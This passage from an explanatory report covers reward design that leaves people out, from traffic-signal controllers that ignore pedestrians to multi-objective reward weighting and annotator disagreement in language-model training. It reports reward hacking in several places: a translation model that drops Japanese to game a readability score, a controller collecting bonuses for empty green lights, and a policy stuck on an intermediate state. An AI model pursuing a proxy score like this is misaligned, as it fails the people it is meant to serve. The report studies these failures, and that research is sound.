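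The model describes one person with several concerns, a "human" who loses well-being and gains revenue, and utility measures whether the exchange was worth it. At the junction, the gains and losses go to different people. The first theorem still predicts what happens to pedestrians, but whether things have become worse overall depends on how one compares a minute of a driver's time with a minute of a pedestrian's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the question of how to combine several people's preferences to future work.

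### When leaving people out does little harm

The proof of the first theorem requires that the groups share a resource. If pedestrians cross the road by a footbridge, they take no green time from drivers and the controller can't affect them, so a designer can safely leave them out of the reward.

Leaving a group out of the reward also does little harm when whatever helps the included groups helps that group too. At a crossing, this depends on the layout. In Manchester, the pedestrian phase stopped all vehicles. On the Melbourne street discussed below, however, pedestrians cross while the traffic alongside them has a green light, so a controller that serves that traffic also serves them. The interests of pedestrians and drivers can still conflict there, for example when the traffic alongside is light and the cross-traffic is heavy.

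A reward that omits pedestrians can serve them poorly even when the same signal plan could benefit both them and drivers. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a controller trained to serve both groups. At ordinary demand, it cut the average pedestrian's wait from 5.9 seconds under fixed-time signals to 2.1 seconds by changing the lights more than five times as often. A controller trained without a pedestrian term might find the same plan because it suits drivers, but if two plans suited drivers equally well, its reward would not favor the one that is better for pedestrians.

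Weak optimisation can also protect people. In the table above, everyone would have been better off if the system had run out of computing power partway. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result for fixed objectives that score outcomes. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, extremely capable pursuit of the objective is catastrophic, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. They are concerned with systems far more powerful than a traffic light, and they note that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been benign.

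Limiting the controller's ability does little to protect pedestrians at the junction, though, because it only has to compare plan X with plan Y to make them lose an hour a day. A firm limit outside the reward is more dependable. The Manchester controller left people standing for so long because it could extend a green light indefinitely. If the signal hardware had forced a crossing phase every two minutes, pedestrians could not have been left waiting that long, even with no pedestrian term in the reward.

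### Counting travellers in Melbourne

In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (February 2026), researchers at the University of Melbourne reviewed 44 papers on deep reinforcement learning for several junctions at once and found only two whose rewards also counted other travellers, such as pedestrians. The review covers only one branch of traffic research. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* reports two out of 45, but its review is nearly identical, so it isn't independent confirmation.

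The Melbourne team trained a controller for three junctions on Elgin Street, simulated with cars, buses and pedestrians. At each step its reward is

r = −(1 × people in delayed vehicles + 1 × pedestrians waiting)

A vehicle counts as delayed when its speed is below 5 kilometres an hour, so a stationary bus with 30 people on board has the same weight in the reward as 30 people waiting at the kerb. The controller's sensors count the pedestrians waiting in each of eight zones at every junction, so it has data on the pedestrians its reward includes.

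The team compared it with two fixed-time systems and several learning systems, running each scenario 20 times. These are the average vehicle delays and pedestrian waits, in seconds, for some of them:

| Controller | Vehicles, off-peak | Pedestrians, off-peak | Vehicles, rush hour | Pedestrians, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 166 | 317 | 311 | 304 |
| Fixed timings with a green wave | 140 | 316 | 258 | 309 |
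| CMRM, another learning system | 156 | 46 | 238 | 57 |
| Headcount reward | 98 | 77 | 134 | 72 |
| Headcount reward without action branching | 130 | 51 | 281 | 55 |

(An average wait of more than five minutes is too long for one ordinary crossing, so the figures probably add up each person's waits along the street.)

The headcount system had the lowest total delay per traveller in all seven scenarios. In the six that included pedestrians, it always gave vehicles the shortest delay and never gave pedestrians the shortest wait. The team attributes this to vehicles carrying many more people, since under a per-minute rule the larger group can easily outweigh the smaller one. Counting pedestrians at full value keeps the system from ignoring them, but it does not guarantee them short waits.

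Counting pedestrians may not explain the whole fall from 317 seconds to 77, because the fixed timings and the learned system differ in more than their purpose. The fixed timings follow a formula based on vehicle numbers and can't respond when a queue forms. The learned system would probably have beaten them on some measures even with a reward for vehicles alone.

The learning systems are a poor comparison too. The study describes their algorithms and settings but not their rewards, so CMRM's shorter pedestrian waits could come from its reward, its algorithm or both. The last row of the table is more informative because the team kept the headcount reward and changed only how the controller chooses its actions. With action branching, the controller makes separate decisions about how to divide the green time at each junction and how long the next two phases last at all junctions. Without it,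 and with both weights still at 1, off-peak pedestrians waited 26 seconds less and vehicles were delayed 31 seconds more.

Smaller technical choices had similar effects. In the off-peak scenario, raising the learning rate (how far the system adjusts after each batch of experience) from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average pedestrian wait from 77 to 49 seconds and added only about 2 seconds for vehicles. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.98 lengthened the pedestrian wait to 120 seconds. Some of this variation may be luck in training, but someone who compares two rewards only once could easily mistake it for an effect of the weights.

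A clean test would train the same controller twice on the same street, with pedestrians present, once with their weight at 1 and once at 0. None of these studies does this:

- *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) put pedestrians' waiting in the reward and cut it by 75.6% compared with a greedy rule and by 87.7% compared with fixed timings, while also shortening waits for vehicles. It considers the reward the probable reason, since both rivals look only at vehicles, but like the Melbourne baselines they also differ in how they control the lights.
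- *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) does remove terms from a reward and retrain. Without the penalty on waiting, average vehicle delay rose by 10.3%. Without that penalty or the one on queues, delay exceeded that of fixed timings by more than half. But both penalties concern vehicles.
- Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton kept a pedestrian term in all the rewards they defined.
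- The seventh Melbourne scenario removes the pedestrians themselves, so there are no waits left to measure.

The missing experiment would not take long. The Melbourne controller trained in about 11 hours for the off-peak scenario, though each version would need several runs to separate the effect of the weight from luck. The result would probably be less dramatic than in Manchester, because each pair of phases lasts at most 70 seconds. Every phase therefore comes round within 140 seconds whatever the reward, so pedestrians would still get to cross.

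### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everyone a system may affect can penalise the system for changing things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to add a large penalty based on how much the world differs from how it would have been without the system. Other researchers have tried to learn such penalties from demonstrations, or have compared versions of them in small grid worlds.

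In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a perfect version of this idea works. If the robot holds every omitted attribute exactly at its starting value, and the proxy scores the remaining attributes as the person would, then any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though it may be small. The recommender in the table starts with diversity and well-being each at 7, which uses 98 of the 100 units. If both stay there, revenue and engagement are already at their maximum total of 2. The system does no harm, but utility stays at 16 when 20 was possible.

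Penalties are harder to apply when the system exists to change how long people wait. Suppose pedestrians waited 60 minutes a day under the junction's old lights. A penalty on any change in W is the same for plan X (30 minutes) and plan Y (90 minutes), because each differs from the old figure by 30, so the controller still chooses Y. If the designer penalises only increases, plan Y costs 85 + 30k, where k is the penalty per extra minute, and the controller chooses plan X if k is more than about 17 cents.

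By then the designer has named pedestrians, measured their waiting and chosen a weight for it. A penalty that covered people nobody has named would have to compare whole states of the world, and it would need some rule for weighing an extra minute at the kerb against, say, a change in the number of parked cars. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves expect the idea to remain difficult to implement robustly. Taking the old lights as the baseline also preserves any unfairness in them, as it does with the Nash product.

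### Counting effects on others

Another approach is to define the reward over a broad class of people, so that it covers individuals the designer did not think of. The Melbourne reward partly does this by counting delayed travellers, so a new bus service would need no new term. But the study's overview of travellers also includes cyclists, who are missing from both its formula and the modes listed for its simulation. A reward meant to cover every traveller can therefore still omit those nobody counts. It also leaves out residents who hear engines idling outside, because they are not travellers.

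When a group's interests are hard to measure, designers may reward a stand-in, such as a bonus each time the pedestrian light at the junction turns green. The controller could then collect the bonus by showing many short green lights when no one is waiting. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse an extreme version of this problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their three-state example, a system has to pass through a costly intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and then has to wait a long time for another chance. If the reward gives even slight credit for the intermediate state, the best policy can be to stay there forever, which is the worst possible result for the person the system is meant to serve. Their proof covers only that example, but it is a reason to reward shorter waits directly and treat green lights as a means to them.

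### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. Their method therefore treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as its definition. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would score under the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two candidates would have approved equally of everything the system could do in training, the written reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

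"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer imagines a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, and writes a reward for those three kinds of terrain. The test maps also contain lava, on 5% of the squares. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot works out that rewards with very different weights on lava would all have led to the same behaviour in training, so it can't trust the weight it has. It then samples plausible rewards and chooses the route with the best worst-case score across them, which takes it around the lava.

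A harder version of the test gave the robot no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. With this method, the robot still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward was based directly on those numbers. All the systems did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Whether this would help pedestrians depends on where they were missing. Suppose the junction's true reward values a pedestrian's minute at either 0 or 50 cents, and both seem equally likely at first. If the designer's simulator contained no pedestrians, both values would have produced the same behaviour there, so the written reward gives no reason to change the 50% probability of each. The average value is then 25 cents, well above the switching point of 8 cents, so even a controller that uses the average picks plan X.

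Now suppose the simulator did contain pedestrians and the designer still wrote −(F + 0.5 D). Assume also that β is 0.1 and that the designer could only have left pedestrians out or valued their time at 50 cents. The chance that their time matters then falls to 11%, because a competent designer who cared about them would have been unlikely to write a reward that leads to plan Y. The average value drops to about 5 cents, and plan Y again scores higher. A controller that plans for the worst case might still choose plan X, but only if its sample still includes a reward that values pedestrians, which becomes less likely as β rises.

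The method therefore protects people the designer never had the chance to consider better than people the designer saw and overlooked, because it treats the oversight as a decision. It also needs sensors that register pedestrians in some form, and a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer round a pot of gold as readily as lava. They also acknowledge that they used small grid worlds and rewards that are weighted sums. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar cases instead of avoiding them.

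### Revising the reward over time

Designers can also expect the reward to be wrong and plan to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person regularly inspects the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This does not help if the robot may do anything that raises the proxy, because it could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection. The safest choice in that case is to switch it off at once.

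The result is better if we assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so makes possible a gain in the proxy. Then, if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to be real improvements. The person has to revise the proxy as sensitivities change, and the robot must not interfere with the revisions or alter the world faster than the person can react.

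Revising the proxy each round while keeping omitted attributes fixed is enough to reach the best possible state. Each round's proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. The recommender's four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. In the first round, it can trade revenue against well-being while the other two stay fixed, which brings revenue and well-being to 5 each and raises utility from 16 to 18. In the second round, it trades engagement against diversity, and utility reaches 20. If only revenue and engagement could change, the recommender could not move at all.

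A council could log pedestrians' waits every month and raise v when they get too long. Each mistake would affect pedestrians until the next review. That may be acceptable when the mistake means a few extra minutes at a kerb, but not when it means a care robot presses too hard on a patient. The council would have to log the waits separately because the reward does not include them, and F + 0.5 D could fall even as waits grew.

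The model's guarantees depend on regular reviews and on a stronger assumption, that the person knows every attribute and how much each matters at the moment, and leaves some out only because the proxy has room for a limited number. Few designers know that much. The council can correct the weight on pedestrians once it has measured their waits, but if nobody has counted the cyclists, their delay will be missing from both the reward and the monthly log, and the council may learn of it only if cyclists complain.

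## How are competing objectives and groups weighed in training language models?

Developers of language models also combine several aims into one number. They may want answers to be helpful, safe, accurate and short, and these aims can conflict. Some of the scores they add up come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Before the developers apply any weights, this model has already averaged the preferences of people who disagree.

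### From comparisons to scores

The second model is called a reward model. To train one, developers show annotators (the people who judge answers) two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores to the recorded choices by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

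The reward model can then score answers that nobody has judged, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write answers with high scores. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which also subtracts a penalty from the score when the language model moves away from its starting point.

Other scores come from simple programs that check a maths answer against the known solution or measure its length. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three weighted sums with fixed weights on maths problems, scoring each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The sum meant to favour accuracy gave it a weight of 0.5 and gave conciseness and clarity 0.25 each. Under these weights, a wrong answer that is short and clear gets a reward of 0.5, the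 same as a correct answer that is long and unclear. The sum meant to favour efficiency gave accuracy 0.25 and the other two 0.375 each, so the wrong answer gets 0.75 and the correct one 0.25.

### Scaling scores within a batch of answers

Many researchers train language models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the language model writes a batch of answers. The algorithm adds up each answer's scores and converts the total into an advantage:

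advantage = (total − average total in the batch) / standard deviation of the totals

The standard deviation measures how widely the totals spread around their average. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

As at the junction, a score that varies little has little influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show in *MO-GRPO* that if the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between one score and the advantage is that score's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two such scores have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's standard deviation is √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first score and 0.98 with the second.

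Ichihara and colleagues saw the consequences when they trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They added a score for accuracy to a score for readability. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. It "translated" a sentence about technology and working from home into a shorter English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Over the whole test set, this model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. (A readability measure that gives English text nearly full marks for Japanese is also to blame.)

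They fix this by scaling each score separately before adding them. Two uncorrelated scores then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spreads. With this change, the same model finished at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. *GDPO*, from the chip company NVIDIA, also scales each score separately, then rescales the sums across all the questions in a training step.

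The order of scaling and adding rewards also matters when different answers have the same total. In an invented batch of four answers, one is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is both wrong and long.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage if added first | Advantage if scaled first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
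| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

If the algorithm adds first, it encourages the correct answer and the two short ones equally. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that adding first gives many different combinations of scores the same advantage. Scaling first distinguishes the correct answer from the short ones, but favours it only because correct answers were rarer in this batch. If two answers had been correct and one short, the short wrong answer would have received 0.63 and the correct ones 0.37. The trade-off rate between correctness and brevity therefore changes from question to question, even though the weights stay equal.

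Separate scaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If a batch has two answers with safety scores of 0.98 and 0.99, scaling turns those scores into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values it would produce from scores of 0 and 1.

*GDPO* overstates its advantage in an example with three answers, two of which earn only the first reward while the third earns only the second. It claims that scaling the rewards separately still produces a useful signal. The scaled values for each reward are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel when added, so neither method provides a training signal from this batch.

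Other developers have changed the divisor. According to *GDPO*, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, to avoid a bias related to question difficulty. NVIDIA's researchers tried this variant on a small model learning to use software tools. The model was about as accurate as it was under ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. This test doesn't show that DeepSeek's much larger model had the same problem. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a divisor based on the correlations between scores, which keeps scores with large numerical ranges from dominating the divisor. The weighted total stays the same, so the ranking of answers to any one question does too, and a score that varies widely can still dominate that ranking.

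The evidence on whether scaling rewards separately helps is mixed. In *Two is better than one* (2026), adding the rewards before scaling them let one of the two dominate the updates by a factor of about ten and lowered accuracy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared scaling first with adding first on science questions, using a combined percentage for accuracy and correct formatting. With one small model, scaling first scored 45.0 and adding first scored 41.4. With two others, scaling first scored 63.3 and 68.0, while adding first scored 63.2 and 68.7.

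### When one objective is easier

Scaling does not stop a model from concentrating on whichever objective is easiest. In another *GDPO* experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters earned one reward for solving maths problems correctly and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and overruns clearly increased only at 0.25.

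Changing the formula worked better. The researchers gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short wrong answer could no longer earn as much as a long correct one. On hard competition problems, this change raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model had solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the limit 85.6% of the time. Lowering the weight on length now also produced steadily more long answers, as expected.

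### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues change the reward during training because some objectives stop improving earlier than others, and with a fixed weight, training continues to focus on an objective that has little room left to improve. When they trained on one objective at a time, conciseness peaked at about step 165 and clarity after step 240.

One of the two proposed methods keeps the weights that people have chosen and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. After each step, the algorithm tests the language model on separate problems. The factor is higher if the model has reached a combination of accuracy, conciseness and clarity that extends the Pareto front of earlier versions.

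This factor leaves the trade-off rates unchanged, and under ordinary GRPO it should have no effect on the advantages. Multiplying every total in a batch by 2 doubles the average and the standard deviation, so the factor cancels out. Lu and colleagues report that with GRPO and the accuracy-focused weights, this method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens. That improvement may be due to chance, unless their software omitted the division by the standard deviation.

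The other method needs no weights from people. It starts with equal weights and calculates a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve that objective fastest. Each objective then gets an influence score

I_i = g_i · (g₁ + … + g_K)

where g_i is the gradient for objective i and K is the number of objectives. The dot product is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. The algorithm multiplies each weight by e^(c I_i), where c sets the size of the adjustment, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Weight therefore moves towards objectives that still have large gradients and whose improvement helps the others. In the main experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

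That experiment trained Qwen3-8B on Math500 problems. With the training algorithm GRPO, the gradient method averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per answer and a clarity score of 0.98 across the versions of the model on the Pareto front. The three fixed weightings had accuracies of 83.0% to 83.6%, used 831 to 861 tokens per answer and scored about 0.95 for clarity. With REINFORCE, the gradient method beat the fixed weightings on all three objectives. With RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers, but the efficiency-focused weighting was one percentage point more accurate.

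Changing the weights may not explain the whole improvement. In Lu and colleagues' test of the other method, GRPO with fixed efficiency-focused weights had already reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.97, practically the same as the gradient method's result. The main difference was the learning rate schedule. However, the gradient method did best overall in further tests that gave every method the same schedule.

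Both methods were less effective for models from the Llama and Ministral families, whose accuracy kept falling as their answers got shorter. The clarity score checks for explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second", so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a clearer explanation.

The gradient method would divide influence among people poorly. Suppose the three objectives belonged to three groups of users, with gradients of 1, 1 and −1 along a single direction. The gradients add up to 1, so the influence scores are also 1, 1 and −1. The method would reduce the third group's weight at every step because that group wants something different from the other two.

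### Choosing weights after training

Liang and colleagues keep the objectives separate during training. Their language model learns a prefix for each reward, which makes it write answers that do well on that reward. It also learns one prefix that makes it write bad answers of every kind. To choose each word, the system takes a weighted sum of the word's scores under the reward prefixes and subtracts a multiple of its score under the bad-answer prefix. People can change the weights without retraining, but memory and computation grow with the number of rewards.

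On the science questions, this method beat its best rival by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points with the three models. Most of the largest gain came from better formatting. The 8.0 seems to result from an arithmetic error, because the table gives one average as 58.45 when the mean of its three percentages is 47.6. Correcting it reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

Adjustable weights let people choose how much each reward counts, but changing a reward model's weight can't separate the preferences of different annotators once the model has combined them.

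### When 40% of annotators disagree

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices when

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The gap is 0.41 whether the minority finds A slightly annoying or seriously harmful, because each annotator only picks an answer. Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit for each person in the majority and worse by 10 units for each person in the minority. The average effect of choosing A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, but A still gets the higher reward.

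If training only maximises the reward, the language model gives A every time, because A has the higher score, rather than giving A 60% of the time and B 40%. The penalty for moving away from the original model makes this less extreme. If the original model gave each answer half the time and the penalty has strength β, the best policy gives A with odds of (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) to 1. It therefore gives A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

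Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study a more general form of this problem, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. In their invented example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need it.

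The weights given to different objectives can also be implicit. In one part of Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, annotators judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. If a developer trains one reward model on both parts without setting explicit weights, the number of comparisons in each part acts as its weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores.

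This rule can produce surprising results when there are more than two answers. Suppose the 60% rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest reward, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. The only change is the addition of C, which everyone considers worse than B. The reward therefore depends on both what people want and which answers the developers include in the comparisons.

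Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50% and A wins again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that something hidden may be affecting the annotators' choices. When they tested this on Anthropic's data without giving the model each annotator's objective, it detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Some users exploit this conflict to trick chatbots into harmful answers. When the researchers marked down answers with uncertain scores, the reward model gave such harmful answers the higher score much less often. A wide range still doesn't show who disagrees or which side has more to lose.

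### Separate rewards for groups

Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, without knowing beforehand who belongs to which group. Their algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each model to the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm trains the language model with a maximin rule, repeatedly finding the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusting the language model to raise that reward.

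They first measured how poorly a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using two groups of simulated annotators. When the groups were the same size, the model was 67% accurate for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72% for the first and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained language models and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to those of the original model. These are the results for one pair of groups:

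| Training | Group 1 (majority where sizes differ) | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, raising the lowest | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Raising the lowest reward helped the second group with little or no loss to the first. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted the separate rewards to equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. Balanced data alone accounts for nearly half of the second group's improvement over the last row. The evaluation used only 50 questions, so a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance. GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following written descriptions of what each group prefers, and real groups may be much harder to separate.

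The method requires developers to record which annotator made each choice and to decide how many groups to look for. Each reward model is also trained on fewer comparisons. A group that is missing from the data or too small to form its own cluster still doesn't get a separate reward.

Comparing rewards between groups is difficult too. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the model predicts that group's choices just as well. But it could change which group appears worst off, and so which group the training helps. Developers have to choose a common baseline, and the groups' choices don't determine which one is right.

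A less extreme rule would still give everyone some weight. Vamplew and colleagues describe one such rule, the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts people's benefits from lowest to highest and puts the largest weight on the lowest. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, benefits of 4 and 5 score 4.3, while benefits of 2 and 8 score 3.8 despite their larger total. They also point out that most multi-objective algorithms work efficiently with only two to four objectives, far too few to give every stakeholder one.

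### The case for pooling

Annotators also disagree because they are tired, careless or misinformed, and Siththaranjan and colleagues count such errors as hidden context too. If a 60–40 split comes from random mistakes, the 40% aren't a group with interests to protect, and pooling annotations reduces the effect of the mistakes. Pooling also lets a reward model learn from everyone about qualities people agree on, such as readability. If ten groups had separate models, each model would have, on average, only a tenth of the data.

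Separate rewards can also give a small group too much power. If a few annotators wanted the model to insult people, a rule that always raises the lowest reward could keep pushing the model toward insults. With pooled rewards, the majority would outvote these annotators, but it would outvote the low-income students too. The two groups differ in what they stand to lose and in whether their demands are reasonable, but records of which answer people picked don't show either difference.

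Better data would help with both approaches. Vamplew and colleagues point to the PRISM Alignment Project, which recorded who gave each rating and how much that person cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and safety. Its participants were more diverse than those in earlier datasets, but they were all online workers, and all of the content is in English.

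## How can the trade-offs be elicited from people before training?

The junction's designer guessed that a minute of drivers' time was worth 50 cents, but could have asked people instead. A survey of drivers alone would still have led to a reward with no term for pedestrians. Drivers know roughly how much fuel they would burn to save a minute, but few would think to mention how long pedestrians wait at the kerb. The designer therefore has to decide whom to ask before writing the questions.

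### Whom to ask

The designer can list the people to ask by working out who is affected by each thing the controller changes. Green time affects drivers, their passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Engines idling at a red light affect residents, and a long queue can affect a patient waiting for an ambulance. Interviewers at the junction will miss some of these people, such as someone who stopped walking that way because crossing took too long. A parent or a school may have to answer for young children.

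Poor recruitment can leave people out of a survey even when they are on the list of those to consult. For example, a questionnaire posted with vehicle registration papers misses most people who don't drive. Boston's survey of school start times similarly underrepresented schools with more disadvantaged students.

Answers from one place may not suit another, so Knox and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could observe its context, allowing one reward function to cover several contexts. When they wrote, they had found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches its stakeholders' interests, so a designer who consults more widely can't easily show how much the reward has improved.

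### Asking why each wish matters

People usually ask for particular changes, such as a longer green light for pedestrians. Shi and Knox suggest that the interviewer keep asking why, to find the reasons for these requests. They take this step from *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), in which Ralph Keeney advises people to work out what they value before they look at the options. The things people want for their own sake are called fundamental objectives.

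Suppose two pedestrians ask for a longer green light. One walks slowly and is afraid of being caught in the road when the traffic starts. The other wants more chances to cross, so as to wait less. A reward for longer green lights could make the first pedestrian safer but the second wait longer, if the controller gave fewer of them. Asking people why they want a change can also expose double counting. Drivers who want fewer red lights and drivers who want shorter queues may all want to arrive sooner, and a weight on each wish would count their time twice.

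It is less clear when the interviewer should stop. If they keep going, every answer ends in happiness or health, which a traffic light can't measure. Shi and Knox stop when the fundamental objectives satisfactorily cover the original wishes, which is a matter of judgement. If an objective has no measure, Shi and Knox suggest breaking it into more concrete parts. For example, a resident's sleep might be measured by the number of loud accelerations between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. If a system could exploit one measure, they suggest using several that it can do well on together only by doing roughly what people want.

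### Swing weighting

Asking people how important each objective is produces answers that are hard to use. Someone who says that pedestrians' waiting is "twice as important" as drivers' delay hasn't said how much waiting they are comparing with how much delay.

Swing weighting gives the respondent definite amounts. The designer first finds the worst and best levels that the available plans could produce. The respondent imagines a day on which everything is at its worst, and picks the one objective to move to its best level first. That move, or swing, gets 100 points. The respondent then scores the other swings in comparison. For plans X and Y, one person's answers might look like this:

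| Objective | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' waiting | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 100 | 1.67 per minute | 83 cents a minute |
| Drivers' delay | 100 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 | 1 per minute | 50 cents a minute |
| Fuel and wear | $60 | $40 | 40 | 2 per dollar | – |

Dividing the points by the size of the swing gives points per unit, and dividing that by 2 points per dollar gives a price in dollars per unit. This person's reward would be −(F + 0.5 D + 0.83 W), and the controller would follow plan X.

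Now suppose the signal hardware already keeps pedestrians' waiting time between 30 and 31 minutes a day. At the same price of 83 cents a minute, that swing should get fewer than 2 points. But a respondent who is thinking about whose interests matter in general may still give pedestrians 100, because people on foot matter as much as they did before. If the designer then uses that answer as an exchange rate, a pedestrian's minute would be priced at $50, or $3,000 an hour.

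Swing weighting doesn't entirely remove this problem, since people can still give points for importance out of habit even when they can see the ranges. It also requires estimating those ranges before training, when nobody knows exactly what the controller will be able to achieve. If the estimates are wrong, the designer should keep the per-unit weights and let the points change.

### Looking up prices

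A designer can also take prices from official sources. Knox and colleagues propose measuring the reward for self-driving cars in a currency, which would let the designer use these prices directly as weights.

The United States Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes dollar values for applicants seeking federal money for transport projects. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values an hour of one person's travel time at $21.80, in 2024 dollars. Caltrans (2026), a comparison of values by California's transport department, notes that federal guidance doubles the rate for waiting time, which makes it $43.60. An earlier edition, USDOT (2024), used the same ratio, with $19.40 for ordinary personal travel and $38.80 for walking, cycling, waiting or standing.

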